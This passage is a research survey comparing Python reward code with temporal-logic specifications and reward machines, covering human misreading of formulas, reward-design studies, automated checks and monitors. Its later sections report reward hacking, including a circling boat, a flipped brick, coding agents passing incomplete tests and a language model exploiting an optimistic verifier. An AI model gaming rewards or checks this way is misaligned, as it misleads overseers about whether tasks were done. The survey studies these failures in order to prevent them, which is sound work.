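People in these experiments could have failed because they misread the specification, or because they understood it but couldn't work out its consequences. Studies of LTL offer evidence on misreading alone. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, mostly about a panel with three coloured lights. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) surveyed more groups and added questions about a version of LTL for runs that end.

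| Group | Errors reading formulas | Errors writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Embedded-systems students, after one lecture on LTL | 39% | 63% |
| Researchers at a symposium on temporal logic, and some colleagues | 20% | 34% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, but every group made more errors writing formulas than reading them. This is mildly encouraging for designers who check formulas written by a language model. Still, researchers in the field misread 15–20% of one-line formulas.

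Three of the mistakes would matter a great deal in training.

Suppose a robot carries bread to a toaster under the formula *gripper closed* U *at slot*, where U means "until". The robot must eventually reach the slot and keep its gripper closed at every step before that. Many people forget the first requirement and think the robot could satisfy the formula by holding the bread forever. Nine of the 11 students in the 2022 group made this mistake when reading formulas. Others believe that the gripper must open when the robot arrives, although the formula sets no rule for the gripper from then on. This second misreading is more dangerous for an auditor, who would be counting on a requirement that isn't there. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses this misreading as its first example of how people misunderstand LTL.

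The formula *person near* → *slow* applies only to the first step unless it has G ("always") in front of it. Without the G, a robot that starts alone in a room satisfies the formula immediately and can then drive past people at any speed. Leaving out an "always" was the most common error in writing formulas in the 2022 study. Readers also tend to assume an "always" that isn't there, and four of the researchers' answers about one such formula contained this mistake.

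**Exactly once.** One question asked for a formula that says the red light is on in exactly one state. A popular wrong answer was

F(red ∧ X G ¬red),

which means that at some point the light is on and that it stays off from the next step onward. A light that flashes 50 times and then goes out satisfies this, because the formula is true at the last flash. The correct version also rules out earlier flashes:

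¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

Four answers from researchers had this flaw, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A robot trained to press a button exactly once, but with the wrong formula, could press it any number of times as long as it eventually stopped.

Specifications are also easy to get wrong when episodes end. In ordinary LTL, G(X red) means that the light is red at every step from the second onward. A finite run has no next step after its last one, so no finite run can satisfy the formula, and an agent trained to satisfy it would never receive a reward.

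Most participants answered paper-style questions without the software that LTL users normally have. A tool could easily have detected that G(X red) is impossible to satisfy, but it would not have flagged F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which is a valid formula for a different task.

### Experts and four numbers

The closest evidence on ordinary rewards comes from people writing them, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The 92% figure that Ma and colleagues cite comes from this paper's survey of 24 practitioners. Booth, Knox and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour to train an agent. They came from four US universities and had either used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were doctoral students.

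The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the true measure of success and the reward that one participant submitted.

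| State of the agent | True measure | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, although the participant explained these numbers with a reasonable-looking ranking of the states from best to worst.

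A rough calculation for food nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids, shows why. Each step of eating earns 0.7 more than a step of drinking, but it also carries a 10% chance of thirst. A thirsty agent has to walk back for nine steps, getting −1 per step instead of 0.3, so it loses 9 × 1.3 = 11.7. That is an average loss of about 1.17 per step of eating, which is more than the 0.7 gained.

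Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of food and water. Only five participants' rewards failed when food and water were in neighbouring corners. Each training run used a random layout, so a participant could easily have tested a faulty reward only in layouts where it worked.

The notation can't explain these failures, because participants had almost nothing to read. In their comments, 83% said they chose numbers by how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time. Most had thought about which states to reward, but not about what an optimiser would do with those rewards. An auditor reading a reward machine's transition table could make the same mistake.

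The shaping was also unnecessary, because every available algorithm could learn from the true measure itself. Any participant could have submitted that measure as 0, 0, 1, 1, but 29 of the 30 added something to it.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards to a learning algorithm or its settings. This figure represents 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Those 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted another that scored about 1,000. This is a broad definition of overfitting, because a final reward could do better than the earlier one with two of the algorithms and still count as overfitted based on the third.

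Their computer experiments provide stronger evidence. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the results. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, so a reward's performance with one discount factor was almost no help in predicting its performance with the other.

### Goals and score tables

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) comes closest to comparing the two forms directly. Its participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course, worked with both goals and rewards in three simple settings: a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward was a table of scores for taking certain actions while certain facts were true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding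 the suitcase.

Fifteen people saw a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They chose correctly in 42 of 45 cases with goals (93%) and 41 of 45 with rewards (91%). Most still found goals easier and more intuitive. Similarly, Siu and colleagues' participants preferred English text but did no better with it.

Other participants watched a video and wrote an objective that would produce the same behaviour. Rani and colleagues ran this part three times.

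| Version | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlighted facts that stopped being true | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts alone | 67% | 67% |

Goals did poorly in the first version because people listed facts from the middle of the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. No final state could satisfy such a list. In temporal logic, the formula F(holding ∧ F delivered) describes what people saw. The result therefore counts against goals that mention only the final state, and suggests that people naturally describe tasks as sequences, which formulas and reward machines are designed to express.

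The high scores for reading rewards need similarly careful interpretation. The tasks were deterministic and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, so the study excluded the repeatable rewards that cause so much trouble in reward code. Participants also chose among three videos, which is much easier than searching for a bad behaviour that nobody has shown them.

### Watching the agent

People can also judge the resulting behaviour without reading the reward function. For Eureka, 20 people watched two videos of a running humanoid in random order. Most preferred the gait shaped by a person's comments, although that humanoid ran a little more slowly than the one trained on the best reward from the automatic search. Ma and colleagues describe the preferred gait as safer and more stable.

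Without training, these viewers noticed a quality missing from the fitness function, which measured forward progress. But all 20 judged the same pair of videos, so this is one successful comparison and doesn't show how reliably people spot faults. They also had a better gait to compare with, and a person who watches a single robot may not realise what is missing. Videos can also mislead, as in the case of the gripper that hovered in front of its object.

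Video also shows only what a trained policy has already done, whereas an auditor reading the objective can, in principle, find a loophole before any agent does. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a way to combine the two approaches by introducing a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of behaviour.

### An experiment with both forms

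The accuracy figures from these studies look comparable and mostly aren't.

| Study | What people worked with | What they had to do | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | STL specification | Decide whether every allowed plan wins, and if not, why | 45% | 33% |
| Hurley and colleagues | STL specification in words | Decide whether every allowed path wins | 65% | 50% |
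| Greenman and colleagues, researchers in 2021 | One-line LTL formula | Say what it means | 85% | near 0% |
| Rani and colleagues | List of goals | Pick the matching video | 93% | 33% |
| Rani and colleagues | Table of scores | Pick the matching video | 91% | 33% |
| Booth and colleagues | Four numbers of their own | Write a reward that works in every layout | 47% | unknown |

Only the two rows from Rani and colleagues come from the same people doing the same task. The 45% from capture the flag doesn't show that code is easier to read, because nobody in that experiment saw code. Overall, people did well when they had to recognise a given behaviour and badly when they had to consider every behaviour that an objective allowed. What people were asked probably explains more of the variation than the notation does.

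No published study seems to have shown the same people reward code and a formal specification for the same tasks, or to have measured how well people find faults in reward code written by a language model. An experiment to do this wouldn't be hard to run. A language model could write each objective twice, as a Python reward and as a reward machine with its labelling functions. The researchers would plant matching faults in half of the pairs, such as a repeatable bonus or a door check that accepts the wrong door. Each participant would see every task once, half as Python and half as reward machines, along with the discount factor and the time limit.

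Participants would decide whether an agent could score well without doing the task and, if so, draw what it would do. Software could then score the drawing under the written objective to identify people who answered correctly for the wrong reason. The researchers should count missed faults and false alarms separately, because a participant who approved every objective would get half of the answers right. They could also show an extra group the reward machines without their labelling functions, to measure how many faults people miss when they read only the transition table.

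Detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% would take roughly 325 judgements for each form, or about 33 people each judging ten objectives per form. The real number would be higher, because one person's answers aren't independent. Recruiting enough people shouldn't be hard if the tasks suit beginners. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 409 people programmed a simulated robot online. Finding enough engineers who can read both Python and reward machines would be harder.

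## Automated checks on rewards and specifications

People found it hard to search through possible behaviours. Software can do some of this searching, but the available checks depend on the form of the objective.

| | Before training | During or after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Does it run? How does it differ from another reward? Does it rank recorded runs as a person would? | Which components are rising? Do short trial runs succeed? |
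| Formal specification | Can any run satisfy it? Do two versions agree? Which runs in a model of the environment satisfy it? | Does the policy satisfy it only vacuously? Has the current run violated it? |

### Running and logging reward code

The simplest check runs the reward function on a few recorded steps and confirms that it returns a finite number. Wang and colleagues use a slightly more thorough test, which checks for undocumented variables and invalid action numbers. Both tests find only bugs, so a function that adds 0.02 for every forward step would pass.

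During training, software can log each component of the reward separately, as Eureka does. For the agent that walked in circles, such a log would show the forward bonus rising while the goal reward stayed near zero. But a log contains only what the code computes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this limit for language models trained with a program that accepts or rejects their answers. It pairs one training record with three rules for which accepted answers are actually correct. The record is the same under all three rules, so it cannot show whether correctness rose or fell.

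### Comparing two rewards without training

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that requires no training. It has three steps:

1. Collect a sample of transitions, for example from an agent that acts at random.
2. Remove any potential-based shaping from both rewards. For a move from s to s′, take the reward, add γ times the average reward for leaving s′, subtract the average reward for leaving s, and subtract γ times the overall average reward.
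3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across the sample. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement.

The second step is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose DoorKey had only two states, with and without the key, and both were equally common. Under the potential-based shaping described earlier, picking up the key earns 0.198. The average reward is −0.101 for leaving the "key" state, 0.099 for leaving the "no key" state, and −0.001 overall. The adjusted reward for picking up the key is therefore

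0.198 + 0.99 × (−0.101) − 0.099 − 0.99 × (−0.001) = 0,

so the shaping disappears. Claude Haiku's bonus of 0.01 for every step with the key doesn't. After adjustment, it is 0.005 for steps that end with the key and −0.005 for steps that end without it.

This suggests a test for generated reward code. If the generated reward's distance from the built-in reward is 0, the language model has only added harmless shaping or changed the scale. A larger distance doesn't prove a fault, because two quite different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

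A small distance between two reward functions can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from preferences.

| | Learned reward | Mirage |
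|---|---|---|
| Distance from true reward, random runs | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| Distance from true reward, expert runs | 0.100 | 0.00005 |
| Distance from true reward, mixture of both | 0.057 | 0.397 |
| True return after training on it | −5.6 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. Random and expert runs rarely reached the trap, so Mirage looked like the better of the two rewards on either sample. The mixed runs often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal, which exposed the trap. An auditor who didn't know about the trap would have had no particular reason to choose the mixture.

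Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much true return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. With γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 guarantees that the loss is at most 16 times the reward's typical size on one step. The figure of 16 assumes that the sample contains every transition the trained agents will make, at least as often as they make it. The limit rises in proportion if some of those transitions are rarer in the sample.

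*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises the averages in the second step because they can include transitions unlike any that a learned reward was trained on, and the reward's values for those transitions are inaccurate. This criticism does not apply to reward code, which has no training data. However, Haiku's function also stores information from earlier steps, so an auditor would have to treat that information as part of the state.

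### Agreement with human rankings

EPIC needs a reference reward, while the score introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* needs only a person's preferences between runs. Software computes the discounted return of each run and counts the pairs on which the reward agrees or disagrees with the person. Without ties, the score is

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs,

so it ranges from −1 to 1.

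On the large DoorKey grid, Haiku's code made holding the key forever worth 1.0 and finishing worth at most 0.93. If a person ranks finishing first, holding the key forever second and never touching it last, the reward reverses the top two. It agrees with the person on two pairs of runs and disagrees on one, for a score of 0.33. Without the run that holds the key forever, the score would be 1. Because the calculation includes the discount factor γ, this check can catch a bonus that is safe at one value of γ and harmful at another.

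In a study with 11 practitioners, seeing the score alongside the reward functions, rather than the functions alone, raised the success rate of choosing a good one by 41%. The task was Hungry Thirsty, for which more than half of Booth and colleagues' participants had submitted a faulty reward function. The result is encouraging, though choosing between finished reward functions is easier than writing one.

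Other systems save training time by using rankings to reject generated code before training. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) has a language model write rewards for a racing game, and trains agents only on the rewards that agree best with stored preferences. A video-capable model supplies those preferences by comparing earlier agents, so the stored runs may not include a trick that no earlier agent has found. *PROF* (2025) checks whether a reward ranks expert runs above other recorded runs and above copies of the expert runs with random noise added. Adding random noise is unlikely to produce a run in which the agent keeps holding a key, so the check may miss a reward that favors this behavior.

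*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) tries to avoid this limitation by asking for preferences between imagined runs. In principle, these could include the patient key-holder before any agent has learned to behave that way. Each imagined run consists of values for features that a language model chose, which worked much better than imagining the simulator's raw observations. But a behaviour can't appear in a ranking if none of the chosen features describes it. The experiments also used the true reward to generate the preferences, so they don't show how well people would judge imagined runs.

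### Trial runs at different stages

In a short trial run, the agent produces the behaviour to check, so nobody has to imagine it in advance. Wang and colleagues used such trials to revise the reward functions Haiku wrote, although their rule for detecting reward hacking raised false alarms. A more basic problem is that an agent with so little training may be too unskilled to benefit from a good reward function or exploit a bad one.

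*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how the agent's skill affects these trials. The method saves a partly trained agent, briefly trains a copy of it on each candidate reward, and scores all the copies on the same measure of success. Starting from the same agent prevents luck in early training from favouring one reward.

The main task was to open a cabinet drawer with a robot arm. Wu and colleagues compared three candidate rewards, here called A, B and C. They repeated each comparison and counted it as informative if the same reward usually won by a clear margin. The table shows the winner of each informative comparison.

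| Training before the comparison | 50 further updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 updates | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| 1,000 updates | unclear | unclear | C | C |
| 1,500 updates | B | B | unclear | C |
| 2,000 updates | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

They conclude that rankings are unreliable early on and become informative once the agent is competent enough. The table supports the first claim better than the second. At 1,500 updates, the short trials favoured B and the longest favoured C, and both results looked clear. At 2,000 updates, no comparison was clear. The trials also require a lot of training. Testing three rewards at four stages for 400 updates each takes 4,800 updates, before any repeats.

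Their main result concerns what to do when the best reward changes during training. Starting with a reward that gave frequent guidance and then switching to one closer to the task produced a peak success score of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for using the second reward throughout. The final scores were 0.163 and 0.022. Each score is an average of eight runs, and the difference in peaks was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). Training on the second reward alone, with as much extra training as the trials had used, raised its peak to 0.339, but its final score was only 0.019.

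People designed those three rewards. In two sets of rewards written by language models, the same early switch raised the average peak from 0.145 to 0.207 in one set and from 0.211 to 0.639 in the other. When Wu and colleagues chose a schedule on some runs and tested it on others, they chose the switch for only one of these sets, so no single schedule was best. As in Eureka, every comparison was made on the assumption that a separate measure of success was available.

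### Contradictions, differences and loops

A formula has exact semantics, so software can analyse it without running an agent. A satisfiability checker tests whether at least one run makes the formula true. *LTLGuard* (2026) applies one to formulas written by language models. The checker returns an example run if one exists, and otherwise a small contradictory part of the formula. For "eventually enter the corridor, never enter the corridor, and eventually deliver the parcel", it could return just the two statements about the corridor.

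This check does not account for the building's layout, so "Eventually reach the kitchen and never enter the corridor" passes as logically satisfiable even if the corridor is the only way to the kitchen.

Software compares two formulas by searching for a run that satisfies one and violates the other. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) does this with the Spot library, and also flags formulas that every run satisfies. The comparison would catch the common wrong formula for "the red light is on exactly once", but only if the correct formula were available. Without it, a designer could have two language models translate the same sentence and examine a run that satisfies only one of their formulas. This would miss any mistake that both models made.

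Reward machines allow a similar comparison. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that if two machines give different rewards for some label sequence that the environment can produce, they also differ on one of limited length. A program can therefore run both machines side by side and search every pair of states they can reach. Two machines with four states each have 16 pairs, so if all label sequences are possible, any difference must appear within 16 steps. Exact equality is often too strict a test. For example, GPT-4o's DoorKey machine and a machine that rewards only success differ as soon as the agent picks up the key. Parac and Ardon therefore compared which label sequences complete the task.

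A program can also search a reward machine's transition table for loops with a positive total reward. A standard graph algorithm would have found the loop in Creus Castanver and colleagues' Meta-World machine. This check is probably the clearest practical advantage of reward machines with fixed rewards. Ordinary Python code has no such table, so a program would first have to work out which sequences of states the code allows.

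### Model checking and vacuity

A model checker takes a formula and a model of a system, which lists the system's possible states and the moves between them. It either establishes that every possible run satisfies the formula or returns a counterexample, a run that violates it. A model checker could have done the job that Siu and colleagues gave to people in capture the flag. Given a definition of winning, which somebody would have to write, it would look for a run that satisfies the specification but loses the game, such as the one in which blue stays at the flag.

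A formula can also hold for the wrong reason. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) cites IBM researchers who observed that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

The usual test replaces one part of the formula with whichever of "true" or "false" makes the formula harder to satisfy, then runs the model checker again. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference. (This simple version works when the part occurs only once.) Take "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot eventually stops":

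G(alarm → F stopped)

Replacing "F stopped" with "false" gives G(alarm → false), which means the alarm never sounds. Replacing "alarm" with "true" gives G F stopped, which means the robot stops again and again, or for good. The table shows the verdicts over all possible runs of three systems.

| System | Original formula | Alarm never sounds | Robot always stops again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm is disconnected and the robot keeps moving | holds | holds | fails |
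| The alarm may sound and the robot never moves at all | holds | fails | holds |
| The alarm may sound, and the robot keeps moving unless it does, then stops | holds | fails | fails |

All three systems satisfy the original formula, but only the last does so non-vacuously. In the first, the rule about stopping is never tested. In the second, the robot's behaviour does not depend on the alarm.

In reinforcement learning, this test needs to include the trained policy. In the example of the robot that avoids requests by staying in a store cupboard, the environment allows both requests and deliveries, so a checker run before training would find nothing wrong. The formula becomes vacuous only once the robot has learned to hide. For signal temporal logic, *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) presents an algorithm that finds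 recorded runs that satisfy a specification vacuously. It is easier to apply because it needs recordings but no model of the environment.

Language models that write specifications can also exploit vacuity. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write specifications for computer programs and gives no reward for trivial ones such as "the result satisfies true". Without this rule, a trivial specification that passes verification could score higher than a meaningful one that fails.

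The main difficulty in model checking is building the model. A small grid world has few enough states to list, but an arm with seven joints and 100 positions per joint has 100⁷ (100 trillion) states, even without counting speeds or objects. Engineers can simplify the model, but the result may then not hold for the real robot. If the policy is a neural network, they also have to include the network's outputs in the model.

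### Monitors and labels

A runtime monitor needs no model because it checks only the run in progress. It updates the formula's automaton at every step and reports whether the run has satisfied the formula, violated it or done neither yet. This works well for "never touch the table", because a single touch violates it. The monitor can never reach a verdict on the alarm formula, because the alarm could always sound later and the robot could always stop later. If the robot had to stop within five seconds, the monitor could report a violation five seconds after an ignored alarm.

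Neither monitors nor model checkers test whether the labelling function's labels match the world. Gurfinkel and Chechik define the labels as part of the model, and a monitor that uses the same labelling function as the reward would repeat that function's errors.

In a simulator, a designer can reduce this problem by giving the monitor a separate source of labels. If the reward uses camera images, the monitor can use the true positions of objects, and any disagreement between the reward and the monitor is worth investigating. This ordinary form of testing would work equally well for reward code.

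### Evidence from coding agents

A program's tests are a kind of executable specification, so agents that write software provide more data on incomplete checks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined agent runs that had passed their tests and that other researchers then used as training data. Of 873 solutions compared with a reference fix, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case that the task described. This is an upper bound on the number of wrong solutions. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear, but no person checked those labels. One wrong solution skipped the exact item that the test examined.

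Adding correct tests is hard. When a language model wrote tests to close such gaps, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct solution. In one experiment, a language model serving as judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The remedy is to run every new test on a solution known to be good and one known to be bad. Designers of robot rewards can do the same with recorded episodes, but they seldom have a reference as useful as a correct program, because two good policies may move a robot very differently and a difference from the reference is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake.

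In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules covered only 124,416 possible situations, so the researchers could compute exactly which reasons mattered. One of their deliberately incomplete checks tested whether the reasons in an explanation were sufficient for the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. A model trained on this check learned to list nearly everything. Its score on the check reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to about 0.87.

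Arunkumar and colleagues call this check optimistic because it tends to score explanations above their true value. Before training, they tested it on explanations written to be good or bad in known ways, and it scored the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time. The damage recurred in all ten replication runs, but was clearly larger than the noise in only seven. It was also much smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with 0.22 originally. Such a test can therefore indicate that a check is exploitable, but not how much harm will follow.

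A robot specification can be incomplete in the same way. "Eventually press the green button" is true no matter how many other buttons the robot presses. But an explanation is a single short text whose true score can be computed, whereas a robot's behaviour takes hundreds of steps and its true score is usually unknown. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes as "largely undeveloped" the robotics research on how far a policy can be optimised against a learned check before the score stops tracking the task.

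## Which documented failures survive a change of form

No published experiment seems to have tested whether formal specifications reduce reward hacking by training the same agent on the same task with each form of reward and counting how often it hacks. The robot-arm study by Li and colleagues comes closest. It trained agents on a formula's robustness score and on hand-written rewards, but it compared learning speed and policy quality. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) did count hacking, but it varied the properties of the reward and not its form. Hacking was 31.2% less frequent when the reward was closely aligned with the true objective, and 18.7% less frequent with dense rewards than with sparse ones. These results make it hard to predict how often agents would hack a formula, since a formula may match the task better but usually gives no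 reward until the end.

### Two studies of one puzzle

Two sets of MiniGrid results appear to provide the missing comparison between reward code and reward machines. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent must move a ball that blocks a door, fetch a key, unlock the door and pick up a box in the next room. Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of reward code, and none led to an average success rate above 0.8%. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report near-perfect reward with a reward machine generated by GPT-4o.

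| | Wang and colleagues | Creus Castanyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the reward | Claude Haiku 4.5, or a person | GPT-4o, with a second model as critic |
| Training algorithm | PPO | Deep Q-network |
| Length of training | 3,000 episodes | 10 million steps |
| Training runs | 10 | 3 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Extra input to the policy | None | Description of the machine's current state |
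| Result | 0.7% (first attempt), 0.6% (refined), 0.8% (hand-written) | Near-perfect reward |

The hand-written reward in Wang and colleagues' experiment also failed, so Haiku's coding can't fully explain the failure. Their agents trained for far fewer than 10 million steps, which would have required each of the 3,000 episodes to last more than 3,300 steps, several times longer than this puzzle normally allows. Training time mattered elsewhere in the study. In KeyCorridor, average success with Haiku's first attempts was 31.2% after 3,000 episodes and 54.8% in runs of 4,500, although results for that task vary a lot.

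The training algorithms also differ, and the versions of the puzzle may too. Wang and colleagues used the S3R1 version of KeyCorridor, while Creus Castanyer and colleagues used the larger S3R3. The choice of language model probably doesn't explain the gap, since Haiku 4.5 is newer than GPT-4o. Reward code can work well in MiniGrid, since refined and hand-written code both succeeded almost every time on the 8×8 DoorKey grid, which Wang and colleagues' agents could learn within their budget.

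Even a fair comparison of these success rates would provide little evidence about reward hacking, because an agent can fail without exploiting anything, for example by never finding the key. Neither study counted how many failures on this puzzle were hacks.

### The same machine in Python

GPT-4o's machine for this puzzle is small enough to rewrite as ordinary reward code:

```python
STEPS = ["has_ball", "has_key", "door_unlocked", "has_box"]
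BONUS = [0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0]

def reward_fn(true_labels, state):
    u = state.get("u", 0)                   # number of steps completed
    if u < 4 and STEPS[u] in true_labels:
        state["u"] = u + 1
        return BONUS[u], state
    if u == 2 and "no_key" in true_labels:  # the agent lost the key
        state["u"] = 1
        return -0.3, state
    return 0.0, state
```

Given the same labels, this function gives the same reward at every step as the original machine. If the policy also receives `state["u"]`, the two training setups are identical, and so is any reward hacking. The notation can therefore matter only indirectly, by affecting which mistakes designers make, what information the policy receives, or how easily people and software find a fault.

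The extra information given to the policy could account for part of Creus Castanyer and colleagues' success. In a separate multi-task test, agents that received the machine's rewards but not a description of its state did worse than agents that received both. Wang and colleagues' policies did not receive the variables that Haiku's code used to track progress. An engineer could have passed those variables to the policy without changing the form of the reward.

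### Rules for the translation

Without a direct experiment, the best available test is to rewrite the reward function from each documented incident in a different notation. A fair rewrite keeps the designer's mistake, because if it also corrects the mistake, any improvement may come from the correction rather than the new notation.

Each verdict below has one of three grades. "Observed" means somebody ran the system and reported the behaviour. "Derived" means the verdict follows from definitions or arithmetic. "Conjectured" means the verdict depends on what a designer or training algorithm would probably do.

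### The circling boat

The boat that OpenAI trained in CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets and circled to collect them. As code, that reward is one line:

```python
reward = targets_hit_this_step
```

The formula F finish ("eventually finish") gives no credit for hitting targets, so a boat that circles forever fails it. But the formula also replaces the designers' objective with a better one. A literal translation of the original objective would be closer to G F target ("hit targets again and again forever"), which the circling boat satisfies. Reward code that gave credit only for crossing the finish line would also have removed the incentive to circle.

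Writing a formula may still have helped indirectly. CoastRunners came with a score that OpenAI could adopt, but games don't come with formulas, so a designer writing one has to decide what the boat should achieve. That might have led OpenAI to specify finishing the race, though this is conjecture.

A reward machine can bring the circling back, even with a large bonus for finishing.

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
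|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (racing) | boat hits a target | u0 | +1 |
| u0 (racing) | boat crosses the finish line | u1 | +10 |
| u1 (finished) | anything | u1 | 0 |

Suppose a circling boat hits one target every 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, its return is

0.99²⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰ + 0.99⁶⁰ + … = 0.99²⁰ / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 4.5.

A boat that hits no targets and finishes at step 100 gets 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7. Circling earns more, even though 10 looks much larger than 1 in the table.

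The margin is small enough that the racing boat would have a higher return than the circling one if it hit a single target in its first 18 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 makes circling worth about 49 and the finish only about 9, so a few targets along the course would no longer be enough. The higher discount factor makes the exploit much more attractive here, although it helped the slow but reliable policy in the earlier "eventually goal" example.

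*ViStep-RL* (2026), which trains agents that work from images, considers rewards that depend only on the agent's previous progress φ and current progress ψ. It proves that the rewards for gaining, losing and regaining progress sum to zero over every possible loop if and only if the reward has the form h(ψ) − h(φ) for some function h. If the reward has this form, the differences cancel when the agent returns to where it started.

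The same cancellation works for reward machines. A designer can give each state a number and set the reward for each transition to the difference between the two states' numbers. A hit that leaves the boat in u0 then earns 0, as it should.

The theorem leaves out discounting. In GPT-4o's DoorKey machine, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.2 and dropping it gives −0.2. With γ = 0.99, an agent that picks up the key and drops it one step later gains 0.2 − 0.198 = 0.002 per cycle. This is harmless because repeating the cycle forever is worth only about 0.1, while picking up the key once and keeping it is worth 0.2.

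A designer might want to reward each target only once. Code can do this with a list of the targets already hit. A reward machine needs a separate state for every combination of targets hit, which means 8 states for three targets and more than a million for 20. For this repair, code is much shorter and probably easier to check.

### One-time rewards as a default

The strongest argument for reward machines here is that they give one-time rewards by default. When an event moves the machine forward, the reward for that transition can't recur unless a later transition returns the machine to the state it left. In a Python reward function, a bonus recurs on every step unless the author adds a variable to stop it.

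Researchers already ask language models to work around this. Wang and colleagues' fuller prompt recommends one-time milestones, and the prompt that Lee and colleagues used for their Eureka baseline asks for a large one-time reward at success. Haiku's DoorKey code gave its key and door bonuses only once each, but then added the per-step bonus for holding the key, which would have looked out of place if the code had used a state machine.

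Language models can also write repeatable rewards into state machines. GPT-4o's state machine for Meta-World contains a loop that earns 0.20 on each pass. Models probably write fewer repeatable rewards as state machines than as code, but nobody has counted.

### The flipped brick

In the Lego-stacking task from Popov and colleagues, at least one version of the code measured the brick's height at its bottom face, so the arm could collect the grasping reward by turning the brick over. All three forms in the table contain this faulty test.

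| Form | Objective |
|---|---|
| Reward code | `if bottom_z > 0.03: r += 0.25` on every step, and 1.0 per step once stacked |
| Formula | F(bottom_z > 0.03 ∧ F stacked) |
| Reward machine | +0.25 the first time bottom_z > 0.03, then +1 when stacked |

Flipping the brick doesn't satisfy the formula, which also requires a finished stack, so the exploit disappears. But an agent rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula earns nothing until it stacks the bricks, and Popov and colleagues' agents failed to learn from such a reward. Sparse rewards are one of the main practical objections to formulas. The usual remedy is to add rewards for intermediate steps, which brings back the faulty height test.

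The exploit still works under the reward machine but earns much less. Leaving the brick upside down for a whole episode could earn up to 37.5 under the code, whereas the machine gives 0.25 once. One-time rewards also remove the incentive to hold a brick and never stack it, as one arm did. Python code with two extra variables would have the same effects. However, the machine would still record a flipped brick as lifted and signal to the policy that this step was complete.

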